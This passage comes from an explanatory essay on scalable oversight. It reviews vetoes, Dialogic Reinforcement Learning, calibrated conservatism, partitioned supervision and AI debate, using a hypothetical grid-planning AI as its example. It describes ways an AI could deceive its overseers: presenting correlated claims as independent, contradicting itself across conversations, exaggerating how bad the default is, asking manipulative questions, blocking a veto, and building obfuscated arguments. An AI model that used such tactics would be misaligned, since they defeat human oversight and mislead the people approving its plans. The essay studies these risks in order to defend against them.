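| It is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 2 or 3 | 1/4 | 0 |

Each of the three claims has a probability of one half, and any two are both true with probability one quarter. Someone who knew all these figures could not tell whether the three claims fit together. Similar examples exist for larger groups, so checking more claims together does not entirely remove the problem.

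### Misleading a judge by choosing the claims

Because a judge sees only a few claims at a time, whoever chooses them can influence the verdict. Geoffrey Irving illustrates this in *Learning the smooth prior* (DeepMind, 2021) with several versions of one sentence. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" might have a 90% chance of being true, and so might a version with "big" in place of "large" and another with "very similar to" in place of "quite like". The chance that all three are true is still about 90%, because they are true or false together. Adding an unrelated claim with a 90% chance, such as that tomatoes are usually red, lowers the figure to about 80%.

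These sentences obviously overlap, but the overlap between claims in a technical plan may be hidden. An AI system could present ten claims that look independent, each with a 90% chance of being true, and argue that there is only a 35% chance that all ten are true. If all ten depend on the same load forecast, the true figure could be close to 90%. The judge would then reject a sound text, even though every individual probability was right.

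A model can also give answers that look reasonable one at a time but cannot all be right. Suppose a transformer will arrive on exactly one day next year, and the judge asks about each day separately. A model could give each day a 1% chance, which adds up to 365% over the year. Irving worried that a procedure covering only some of the days would miss the inconsistency. He hoped that learning the prior could include a step that samples from the whole set and estimates the total. A sample of twenty days would be enough to reveal the problem here, but knowing what to sample is much harder when a description has no natural list of alternatives.

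Separate conversations can hide contradictions too. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it does not. An AI adviser could recommend both policies to people who ask on different days. For the same week in January, the grid model could similarly list a line as out of service when answering the maintenance team and as available when answering the forecasters. Since no complete plan is written out, people would find the contradiction only by comparing the two answers.

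Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that debate could settle the probability of a long text. If one AI estimates it at 10^−30 and another at 10^−24, they can split the text in half, find a half they disagree about, and repeat. A trillion-word text has about 50 billion sentences of twenty words, so 36 halvings would narrow the dispute to one sentence. Irving replied that this seems to assume the probability of the whole text follows from the probabilities of pairs of statements. Shah accepted that a person could not immediately say how probable the last sentence is given all the others, but thought further debate could settle it. Irving did not know what such a debate would look like, or whether a person could check it.

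Irving still hoped that some version of the assumption, perhaps with groups larger than pairs, would be close enough to the truth. Shah worried that more capable AI systems would eventually find and exploit the exceptions, and suggested raising the number of sentences considered together as systems improve. Irving answered that exceptions don't have to get larger as an attacker gets smarter. For example, some computer calculations have rounding errors that stay within a known limit whatever numbers are entered. If researchers understood how the assumption fails, they could leave a similar safety margin. They do not yet have such a limit for large bodies of claims, and Irving acknowledged that learning the prior might not work at all.

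### What became of the idea

About a year after his post, Christiano wrote that he had "generally moved away" from a *Z* much larger than the network trained on the same data. He now expected *Z* to be roughly the size of the network and to reflect its structure. He thought this looked very hard and might only restate the original problem. For the time being, he was considering people with enough time to study all of *Z* in detail, which excludes the grid judge.

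Barnes described one form such a *Z* could take, a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do. The notes might identify one part as a fur detector and another as a pointed-ear detector. People could then see whether the part that recognises huskies relies on fur and ears or on snow. If a boat detector were described as an ear detector, people relying on the notes would label the dogs badly, so the search would reject those notes. Describing a snow detector as a husky detector would not make their labels worse when every labelled husky stands on snow, so people would have to notice that the detector does not use ears or fur.

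This version of the idea overlaps with interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network has learned by examining its internal workings. It also has to exclude a *Z* that tells people to copy a large network's answers, which would fit the data perfectly but teach them nothing. People could give such a *Z* a low prior, but the search would then need to find something equally accurate that they could understand. Barnes told AXRP that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work".

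Nobody appears to have built the full method with a *Z* too long to read. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built a related method on a much smaller scale. People saw a few numbers from a hidden set, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to it. A language model proposed possible rules in English, such as "powers of two", and translated each rule into code that checked which numbers from 1 to 100 obeyed it. Ellis then scored the rules by how well they explained the examples and by a prior fitted to people's ratings.

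The scoring resembles Christiano's formula. Ellis assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the set, apart from a small allowance for error. Up to 100, there are seven powers of two, counting 1, and 50 even numbers, so the four examples are (50/7)^4, or about 2,600, times more probable under "powers of two" than under "even numbers". They are about nine times more probable again under a rule that lists just those four numbers, so "powers of two" can score higher than that rule only if the prior favors it.

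With 50 to 100 proposed rules, Ellis's model closely matched the average ratings of eight people, including ratings held back from the fitting. The match was much worse when the rules were written in code instead of English. The result suggests that a fitted prior over English sentences can capture how people generalise from a few examples. But Ellis was modelling human learning and did not present this as a test of Christiano's method. Each rule was also short enough to judge as a whole, so the experiment did not test whether people can judge a long text from its parts.

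## Letting the judge decline to answer

Even after looking up parts of the grid plan, the judge may be unable to answer some questions, such as whether the new solar equipment will interact badly with the old safety relays. A judge who has to say yes or no will guess. If declining is allowed, the judge can say "I cannot tell" instead, and the system takes its default action, which here is to leave the existing grid as it is. Rejecting the plan has the same effect on the grid, but a developer who trains on the verdicts should treat the two differently, because a rejection is evidence that the plan is bad, while declining shows only that the judge could not assess it.

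### Vetoes on a predicted outcome

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, considered a veto over an AI far more powerful than people. The AI would predict what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. The programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no.

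Such a judge might veto a good outcome. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A better future could horrify people today in the same way. He thought a Last Judge might be necessary but would be hard to set up safely.

Yudkowsky would let the programmers stop the AI but not adjust it until they liked the result: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Repeated vetoes blur that distinction, because someone who keeps rejecting outcomes until they get one they like is steering. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries. Choosing among three outcomes conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. He would be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen tries, because choosing among sixteen outcomes conveys 4 bits.

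In the same proposal, the AI can also decline. If its predictions of people's wishes are too uncertain or contradictory, it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a similar check for a "genie", an AI that carries out one command and then waits for the next. The genie could show its user a prediction of the results and wait for confirmation before starting. *Superintelligence 15*, notes from 2014 for an online reading group on the book, points out that the genie would have to summarise a future too large to describe in a short conversation. To point out a detail that would ruin that future, the genie must know that the detail might bother the user but not whether it would. The grid AI might ask about the hospital's nine hours without power, but if it doesn't know that people care whether those hours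 come all at once, its preview will probably not mention the timing.

An AI may also prevent the judge from using the veto. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a hypothetical machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies and treats any press of a "Regret Button" as a terrible result. When something goes wrong, the user reaches for the button, but a flaming beam crushes them before they can press it. The outcome scores well because the button was never pressed. The lack of a veto is therefore poor evidence of approval, and a system that has not yet received an answer should wait.

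*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that working out what goals a powerful AI should have is still urgent even with a veto. The judge here is a prediction of what some person would think after gaining knowledge and insight. Developers might launch an AI only because they trusted the veto, and a fault could then stop the veto from working. Reckless developers could remove the veto, and sensible ones might disable it if it kept rejecting their designs while a rival prepared to launch something worse.

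Suppose the developers think there is a 10% chance that a fault makes the veto reject every design, and they expect a working veto to reject half of them. If the designs would pass or fail independently, then after five rejections in a row the developers should raise their estimate of the chance of a fault to 78%. But if all five designs share one flaw, the last four rejections add no evidence of a fault, and the estimate should stay at 18%, where it was after the first rejection.

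In the post's longest example, a veto works as designed but fails to prevent a disaster. The designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so their attempt to predict a wiser version of a man called Steve produces something that knows it was never based on a human. It is uncomfortable interfering with anything humans have started, so it approves the launch. Steve does not object because he doesn't understand the mistake, and the AI has no reason to object either. The example is contrived, but it shows a real weakness in replacing a limited judge with an idealised one, because people would also have to check the idealisation. The post compares vetoes to seat belts, which become dangerous when a driver thinks they protect against everything, but it does not oppose using them.

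### Dialogic Reinforcement Learning

A one-bit veto gives the AI no reason for the judge's decision. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has sketched a system called Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, in which the person and the AI question each other throughout and either can refuse to answer. The AI keeps a formal model of the world that includes its observations and possible actions, the person's values, and "corruption", meaning anything that manipulates the person or makes their answers unreliable. An exchange has five steps:

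1. The AI composes a question about this model in a formal language, asking for example how probable a statement is or what value to expect for some quantity.
2. It adds an annotation in plain language, because the formal question is too complicated for a person to understand unaided. The annotation also has to convince the person that it is an accurate translation.
3. It writes a second text that tries to refute the annotation, an idea taken from debate between AI systems.
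4. The person accepts, rejects or grades the annotation.
5. If the annotation is right, the person answers the question or declines.

In the grid plan, the formal question might be about the readings on the hospital's meter, while the annotation translates it as whether the hospital has grid power. A judge who accepted that translation would be answering a different question from the one the AI had asked. The second text could contain the objection that the meter sits behind the generator, and the judge could then reject the annotation. The judge has much less to check than 10 million words, but still depends on the AI to find the objection.

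The person and the AI gradually build a shared language, using terms the person has accepted to define more complicated ones. They can also define a term by examples, provided the AI generalises from them in a fairly restricted way. A mistake in an early definition could affect every later question that uses it.

Kosoy wants to guarantee that the AI eventually serves a person's values nearly as well as possible, given everything the person knows. The usual measure is regret, the value an AI loses compared with a reference agent. The guarantee applies in the limit where the AI values the distant future almost as much as the present. If people may decline to answer, Kosoy either assumes that the questions they can answer are sufficient or weakens the guarantee by using a reference agent that knows only the answers the AI could get by asking.

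Suppose an agent with all of the judge's knowledge could achieve an outcome worth 100, and one with only the obtainable answers could achieve 85. The weaker guarantee ensures that the AI gets close to 85. The AI can meet this guarantee and still lose the other 15 points, which depend on questions the judge cannot answer.

People may also change their minds or contradict themselves. The AI gives later answers priority over earlier ones, and when it finds a contradiction, it explains it to the person and asks them to resolve it. If the judge accepts nine hours without power in January and rejects it in March after visiting the hospital, the AI follows the March answer. That would be a mistake if someone had manipulated the judge in between, which is one reason the model needs to represent corruption.

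Before an irreversible step, the AI asks the person for a committed answer. It waits until shortly before it must choose, so that the person has as long as possible to think. For example, it would ask shortly before demolishing an old substation, not when it first drafts the plan. It also describes the best available trade-offs under each possible answer. The person can still change a committed answer later. The AI can then no longer promise the best overall result, but it does the best it can from that point.

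An AI that searched for the highest-scoring question might find one that manipulates the person. Kosoy would use quantilization, choosing at random from a top fraction of questions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The key assumption is that finding a useful question takes much less searching than finding a malicious one.

If a share ε of ordinary questions is malicious and the AI samples from the top fraction *q*, at most ε/*q* of the sampled questions are malicious. For example, if one ordinary question in a million is malicious and the AI samples from the top 1%, at most one sampled question in 10,000 is malicious. A grid judge could handle 480 questions in 40 hours, and the chance of meeting at least one malicious question in that time would be at most about 5%. If one ordinary question in 1,000 is useful, and all the useful ones rank in the top 1%, then one sampled question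 in ten would be useful. Sampling from the top 0.1% could make nearly all of them useful, but the chance of meeting a malicious question could then be as high as 38%. As the AI learns what corrupts people, it can avoid malicious questions more effectively.

**Answers that could harm the judge.** The judge can also ask questions. The AI translates each one into the formal language and gives arguments for and against the translation. If the judge accepts it, the AI answers as well as it can, although some answers might need a proof that it cannot find. A detailed description of a future could expose the judge to corrupting influences from that future, such as extremely persuasive propaganda. Kosoy suggests limiting answers to small amounts of data, or designing the AI to recognise the danger and withhold the answer or censor part of it while warning that a hazard may be present. The warning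 gives the judge a reason to decline instead of approving a censored description as if it were complete. But the judge cannot inspect the censored part to check whether the AI had a good reason to remove it.

Actions in the physical world need a separate safeguard. At first, the AI follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing or imitating a person, and it departs from it only as it learns enough to stay safe. In one variant, the AI also assigns a small probability to the hypothesis that all its assumptions are wrong and it should shut down. It shuts down as soon as it predicts, with more than a set probability, that the person would confirm this hypothesis at any future time when nothing had corrupted them. Kosoy acknowledges that this would not help if the person realised the problem only after a catastrophe.

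The design assumes that people can express their values in language, that only a small fraction of possible inputs would manipulate them, and that the world is safe enough at first for the baseline policy to work. Kosoy calls it a preliminary description and notes that it has many parts. A proof that the parts together solve one well-defined problem would make the design more convincing.

### How sure the judge should be

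Suppose a good plan gains *G* compared with the default, a bad plan loses *L*, and the default is worth zero. If the plan is good with probability *p*, approving it is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The judge should therefore approve only if

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

If a bad grid plan would lose 99 times as much as a good one would gain, the judge needs to be more than 99% sure.

A convincing plan can easily have less than the required 99% chance of being good. Suppose half of the plans that reach the judge are good, and the judge finds 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones convincing. The 30% is about the lowest rate at which reviewers accepted wrong outputs in the experiments described earlier. A convincing plan then has a 75% chance of being good, so this judge should never approve a plan based on their own impression. For that chance to reach 99%, the judge would have to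 find no more than 0.9% of the bad plans convincing.

Declining also leaves room for another check. If the judge is 90% sure the plan is good, approving it immediately yields −9*G* on average (0.9*G* − 0.1 × 99*G*), while declining yields 0. A further test that reliably distinguished good plans from bad ones would be worth up to 0.9*G*, because the utility could carry out the plan in the 90% of cases where it is good.

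The rule works only if judges know how sure they should be. Confidence ratings provide discouraging but indirect evidence. If Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had declined whenever their confidence was below 4 out of 5, they would have avoided at most 9 of their 43 missed defects. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist made people more confident in their wrong approvals, so an aid like it could remove the doubt that would make a judge decline. These ratings do not measure how often people would use an explicit "I cannot tell" option, because people might behave differently if they had one and knew how harmful a wrong approval would be.

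Letting judges decline to answer helps when they have doubts, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that almost everyone makes confidently, including anyone the judge might consult. Bowkis and colleagues define hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether despite a lack of evidence for it. A physicist of that time would have had little reason to decline a question about the aether.

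### When the default is not safe

Yudkowsky assumed that, until the AI is irrevocably running, people can say no and be no worse off than before. The grid may not offer such a safe default. If its old transformers are failing, leaving them in place could cause blackouts too. When the default is worth *D* instead of zero, the judge should approve if

*p* > (*L* + *D*)/(*L* + *G*).

The table applies this to a good plan worth 1 and a bad plan worth −99.

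| Value of the default | Approve if the chance that the plan is good exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| −9 | 90% |
| −49 | 50% |
| −99 | 0% |

An AI can therefore lower the threshold for approving its plan by exaggerating how badly the existing grid will do without it. The judge needs a forecast for the default from another source and has to review it as carefully as the forecast for the plan.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a way to adjust how readily an agent falls back on its default. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each possible action and the default. The agent adds up the differences between an action's scores and the default's, multiplies the total by a caution factor λ, and subtracts the result from the action's estimated value. For example, if an action is worth 10, its total difference is 4, and the default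 is worth 0, the action beats the default only when λ is below 2.5.

After each action, the method adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is the resulting harm on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the highest acceptable average harm, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α set to 5%, it takes 19 harmless actions to undo the increase in λ from one action that causes the maximum harm. Overman and Bayati prove that average harm eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In their tests on coding tasks and games, the rate of violations closely matched α.

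The proof assumes that enough caution makes the agent safe. If the default itself causes harm, a higher λ only makes the agent choose the default more often. The method also has to observe harm before it can correct for it, so it suits an agent that takes thousands of small, recoverable actions much better than a utility that rebuilds its national grid once.

### Pressure to approve

Judges may also approve because declining has bad consequences for them. Suppose the utility blames the judge for delays, and the judge gives that blame a weight of *K*. They will then approve whenever *p* exceeds (*L* − *K*)/(*L* + *G*). If *L* is 99, *G* is 1 and *K* is 9, their threshold drops from 99% to 90%, as it would if the default were worth −9, even though the old grid is no more dangerous than before. A judge who is 91% sure would approve, although approving loses 8 on average.

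Competition adds to this pressure. *Superintelligence 15* notes that an AI which waits for consent needs people to be available and may be slow. Closely supervised systems could then lose out to more autonomous ones, even if the burden of supervision is small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe. The developers who disabled their veto because of a rival responded to this pressure. A utility can reduce the pressure by deciding in advance what happens when a judge declines, such as assigning a second engineer for another 40 hours, so that declining leads to a normal next step that nobody has to defend.

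### An AI that learns which questions people answer

The questions a judge declines are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 1,000 questions are relevant to the grid plan and the judge can answer 700 of them. Suppose also that answers would reveal a fault for 1% of those 700 and 10% of the other 300, because difficult parts of the plan contain more mistakes. The judge finds 7 faults and misses 30. Using only the answered questions, the judge would estimate a fault rate of 1%, when the true rate is 3.7%.

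That gap arises even if the AI is not trying to exploit the judge, and training could widen it. If unanswered questions do not count against a plan, training that rewards approval favours plans whose faults fall under questions the judge cannot answer. If any unanswered question blocks a plan, training favours plans that people can assess, which is useful, but also plans that only appear easy to assess. An AI that chooses the questions may also learn to leave out the difficult ones. Someone other than the AI should therefore choose at least some of the questions, and the judge should record how many they could not answer.

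Kosoy's weaker guarantee has a related gap, because it compares the AI with an agent that knows only the obtainable answers, and whether an answer is obtainable can depend on how clearly the AI asks. If the AI explains a question badly and the judge declines, the answer would count as unobtainable under a careless definition, and the AI would not have to know it.

### Predicting what the judge would have said

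Kosoy's design also allows the AI to predict an answer instead of asking for it. Christiano argued for a general version of this in an exchange with Yudkowsky (2015). He compared a genie that behaves safely when it regularly consults a person with a "pseudo-genie" that consults the person only occasionally and predicts their response the rest of the time. He claimed that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if it predicted a response inaccurately or if the original genie would also have failed.

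Yudkowsky accepted this only "so long as nothing goes wrong" and doubted that such an AI could predict people reliably enough at the most critical moments. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, but that barrel contains white balls, and the mistake is obvious to the person. A judge's next answer might similarly depend on some part of their values that earlier answers never revealed. Yudkowsky saw this possibility as a reason to keep consulting people.

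A series of predictions can also be wrong as a whole even when each one is reasonable. Yudkowsky describes an important remark that a person would make at least once in 100 rounds. Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in each round, independently of the others. A system that always predicts the most likely response will predict no objection in every round, and each prediction will have a 99% chance of being right. But the real judge has a 63% chance of objecting at least once over 100 rounds, and the system will never predict it. Christiano thought a model could learn to identify most instructions to which a person would strongly object, if developers trained it to flag even a 1% chance of such an objection. The system could then ask the real judge about the flagged instructions.

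Prediction is also less useful when the judge declined for lack of knowledge. An accurate prediction of the judge's answer about the solar equipment and the relays is "I cannot tell". To be more informative, the AI has to predict what the judge would say with more knowledge, and nobody can check that prediction against a real answer.

### Extrapolating from easier questions

Developers can train a model on questions people can answer and hope that it also answers the others correctly. One approach trains an evaluator on easier problems and then uses it to supervise harder ones. Developers must predict how the training will generalise, because they cannot measure performance on the questions people cannot answer. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of generalisation one of the two main options for tasks that people judge badly, along with scalable oversight, but write that there has been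 minimal progress so far on training agents to perform such tasks reliably.

A developer can test part of the extrapolation by training the model on easier questions and then checking its answers to difficult ones that people can still answer. Success shows that the method works across that gap, but questions that nobody can answer may differ in kind. A model might extrapolate well from small substations to large ones and still be wrong about a surge that no engineer has modelled.

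Harris and colleagues' experiment with simple sums (2026), described earlier, gives some hope that extrapolation will work, but Friedl and colleagues' first theorem (2026), also described earlier, shows that perfect verdicts in training alone cannot guarantee it. Extrapolation can therefore suggest an answer where the judge declined, but that answer should not count as approved by the judge without evidence about how the model generalises.

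### Experts who can only rule options out

A specialist who cannot say which answer is right may still know that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without being able to diagnose the illness. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers.

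Their method applies to questions with *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the one in that person's field, so no specialist needs to understand the whole question. A "yes" gives the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

An AI that is right never chooses the option the specialist ruled out. An AI that is wrong chooses it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. If *A* is the AI's accuracy and *q* is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option, then

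*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

For instance, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions answers 70% of them correctly (3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7).

Each partial answer carries less information than a full one. Matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* partial answers. That is about 4 with four options (*K* = 4) and 70% accuracy (*A* = 0.7), and 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

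Yin and colleagues tested the method with a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, on existing multiple-choice tests. The table compares estimates from equal numbers of full and partial answers, 300 of each for the first two tests and 120 for the third. The figures after ± are standard deviations, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Accuracy on the whole test | Estimate from full answers | Estimate from partial answers |
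|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 |

The partial answers gave estimates that were close to the true accuracy on average but varied much more. Combining them with full answers made the estimates more stable. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, partial answers alone were of little use, giving an accuracy of 10.8% with a standard deviation of 16.5 points.

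The estimates can also help improve AI systems. Yin and colleagues used accuracy scores based on partial answers to direct two programs that search for better ways to organise AI agents. On three tests, the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones.

The researchers generated the partial answers in these experiments from the tests' answer keys, not from specialists, so the results show that the mathematics works when every "no" is correct. Specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If errors lower *q* by one percentage point, the estimated accuracy falls by 3 points with four options and by 15 with sixteen. Specialists may also be unsure, and Yin and colleagues suggest treating uncertain answers as a type of noise.

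The method estimates accuracy over many questions but does not settle any one of them. It also needs a list of options that includes the right answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers looking for a fault in a large system could each confirm that it does not come from their own component. For the grid plan, the maintenance team could truthfully say that its schedule is sound, and the forecasters could say the same of their forecast, even though the two documents together leave the grid short of a line in January.

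## How debate lets a judge read only a small part

None of those specialists had a reason to compare the maintenance schedule with the load forecast. Debate gives a second AI system that reason, because it wins by showing the judge a fault in the plan. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a simple version of the game:

1. Two AI debaters receive the same question.
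2. Each gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements.
4. A person decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. That debater wins and the other loses.

In the paper's example, two debaters answer the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says "Alaska" and Bob says "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

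Each statement has to answer the one before it, so the dispute narrows from where to go on holiday to how long it takes to get a passport, without anyone listing the beaches, prices and temperatures of both places. A debater who abandons the point and starts another one loses. This can save the judge a great deal of reading. If every claim rests on ten narrower claims, through six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom, but a single debate passes through only six.

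Irving and colleagues designed debate as a way to train AI systems. They hope that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, in which case training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. Developers could then use the trained system's first answer without holding a debate. A single debate is weaker evidence because, as Barnes told AXRP, a win supports the winner's answer only if the loser was good enough to raise the relevant criticisms.

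The answer can also be a document too long to show the judge, in which case the debaters reveal small parts of it. In a debate about the grid plan, Bob could show the page where a line is scheduled to be out of service in January and the page of the forecast that depends on that line. The judge would read two pages out of 20,000. But the judge must be able to trust that the pages are genuine. Otherwise, the debaters could disagree about what the document says, and the judge couldn't tell who was right.

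Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, with a small neural network as the judge. The network identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. Two programs then each claimed a digit, one of them falsely, and revealed three pixels each. The judge sided with the truthful program on 88.9% of the pictures. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge was choosing between two digits instead of ten. When the other program did not have to commit to one digit in advance, the truthful program won 74.4% of the time.

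Some questions need a longer debate than the judge has time for. Irving and colleagues would therefore let a debater argue that the question cannot be settled in the time available, and reward that debater if the argument holds up. This gives the judge a reasoned case for declining to decide. It works only if debaters cannot win every time by claiming ignorance. Developers would notice if debaters did this constantly, but might not notice if a debater gave a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance.

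### What a short debate can settle in theory

Computer scientists group questions by the time and memory a computer needs to answer them. The class P contains questions a computer can answer in reasonable time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains questions where a computer can check a proposed solution in reasonable time, even if finding one is hard, as with a large sudoku. PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes P and NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

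A judge working alone can settle questions in P, and a judge checking a single AI's solution can settle questions in NP. Irving and colleagues show that a debate of reasonable length lets the same judge settle any question in PSPACE, if both debaters play perfectly.

One example is counting the primes below a million. There are 78,498, but suppose Alice claims 78,499. She correctly says that 41,538 of them are below 500,000, which implies that 36,961 are in the upper half, one too many. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to split that count at 750,000, and Bob again points to the part with the error. After about 20 halvings, they are arguing about one number. The judge checks that Alice's figures add up and tests whether that number is prime.

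The same halving works for a long simulation. If Alice predicts the state of the grid over 40 years, hour by hour, 19 halvings reduce a dispute about the prediction to a single hour. But this fails when the simulation involves chance. Alice could choose mild weather for every hour and produce an implausible 40 years without a storm. Each hour would be plausible by itself, so Bob would have no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. They also describe the link to PSPACE as an analogy, since no real debater plays perfectly.

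### Counting the bits a judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how few bits a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They call this number the debate query complexity of a question. They picture the computation behind an answer as a circuit of simple steps, each of which combines two bits into one. For example, a step might output 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The debate then uses a technique called cross-examination:

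1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob either accepts the results or gives the number of one step whose result does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads that number, looks up Alice's result for the step and its two inputs, and checks the step.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so Bob has something to point to. If every step is right, Bob does not. Giving the number of one step out of *s* takes log₂(*s*) bits, and the result and its two inputs add three more, so the judge reads at most

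log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

For a million steps, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits, about as much information as three typed letters. For a trillion steps, it is 43 bits.

Cross-examination could expose the January fault. Suppose Alice claims that no line is out of service on a day when the forecast relies on it. With 1,000 lines and 365 days, checking this claim takes 365,000 comparisons, plus almost as many steps to combine the results. Bob gives the number of the comparison for the line in January, and the judge reads 23 bits. In practice, the judge would also read the two passages behind the comparison to check that Alice had copied them correctly.

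In another protocol in the paper, the debaters start from the final result and work backwards, taking turns to point to the input that supports their side, until they reach the original data. Alice does not have to write down every step. The judge reads the whole route, which is one bit for each layer of the circuit and one for the data. For a million steps arranged in 1,000 layers, the judge reads 1,001 bits.

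The main theorem applies to any question about *n* bits of input that a debate of reasonable length can settle before an efficient judge. Some debate can also settle that question while the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to log *n*. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's reasoning. The debaters hold the original debate, and then Alice writes out every step an efficient judge would use to reach a verdict on it. Bob points to one step, and the real judge checks only that step. Conversely, an efficient debate can decide any question that a judge can settle by reading so few bits. These questions make up the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each input length.

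No judge can manage with many fewer readings. With ℓ yes-or-no readings, a judge can choose among fewer than 2^ℓ places to look, so a verdict that depends on all *n* bits requires more than log₂ *n* readings. The text of the grid plan contains roughly 480 million bits, at six characters a word and eight bits a character, so a verdict that depended on all of them would take at least 29 readings. Allowing the judge to look in random places and be wrong a third of the time lowers the minimum by only three readings.

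The paper's conclusion gives a figure of "around 20 queries" for a million bits of input, however complex the problem. The theorem's guarantee is weaker, because "proportional to log *n*" allows for a multiplier. If an efficient judge's reasoning took *n*² steps, cross-examination would need 43 bits, which is also tiny compared with the input.

### What the count leaves out

These results measure only the judge's effort. Alice may have to write out a trillion steps, and Bob has to find the wrong one. The proofs assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds it.

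The judge must also be able to check every step correctly, and everyone must agree beforehand on what to compute. "No line is both out of service and in use" translates easily into such steps, but it's much less clear that "this future is good" does. A judge might weigh the hospital's nine hours without power against lower household bills in a single judgement that follows no rule. Alice could propose a rule, such as a price for each lost hour, and Bob could attack it. But the judge would then have to decide whether the rule was right, which is nearly the original question. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists human value judgements among its open problems.

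People can sometimes check a step without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues point out that someone who has never heard of a "left adjoint", a term from advanced mathematics, can still see that if left adjoints are unique and an object is a left adjoint, then the object is unique. They also consider debates of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. Both kinds of judging work in theory, but the researchers acknowledge that people may do them badly.

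Ambiguous wording is another problem. Barnes ran debates among people about physics puzzles, including one about melting icebergs with things frozen inside them. A debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another, but each part looked fine by itself.

The remedy was to let debaters cross-examine earlier copies of each other. A copy of each debater is saved whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which meaning will later be convenient, so it has to choose one or risk contradicting itself.

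The judge also needs to know which disagreement to pursue when each side says the other has made a mistake. Barnes's team had debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. This works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. They then win the points back, while a dishonest debater keeps giving up points without finding a mistake.

### Obfuscated arguments

The honest debater often does not know where an argument goes wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the error.

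A simple example is RSA-2048, a very large number used to test codebreaking methods. A quick calculation proves that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She chooses a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false but not which one. If he could always tell, he could find a factor by halving the search range about a thousand times.

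Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge. Bob could explain that the proof behind the quick calculation is short, so a mistake in it would be easy to find, but a missing factor would be hard to find. In their physics debates, the judge had no such clue. A dishonest debater could build an argument from claims that sounded relevant and had roughly a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer was wrong. With ten such claims, the chance that at least one is false is 99.9%, but the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

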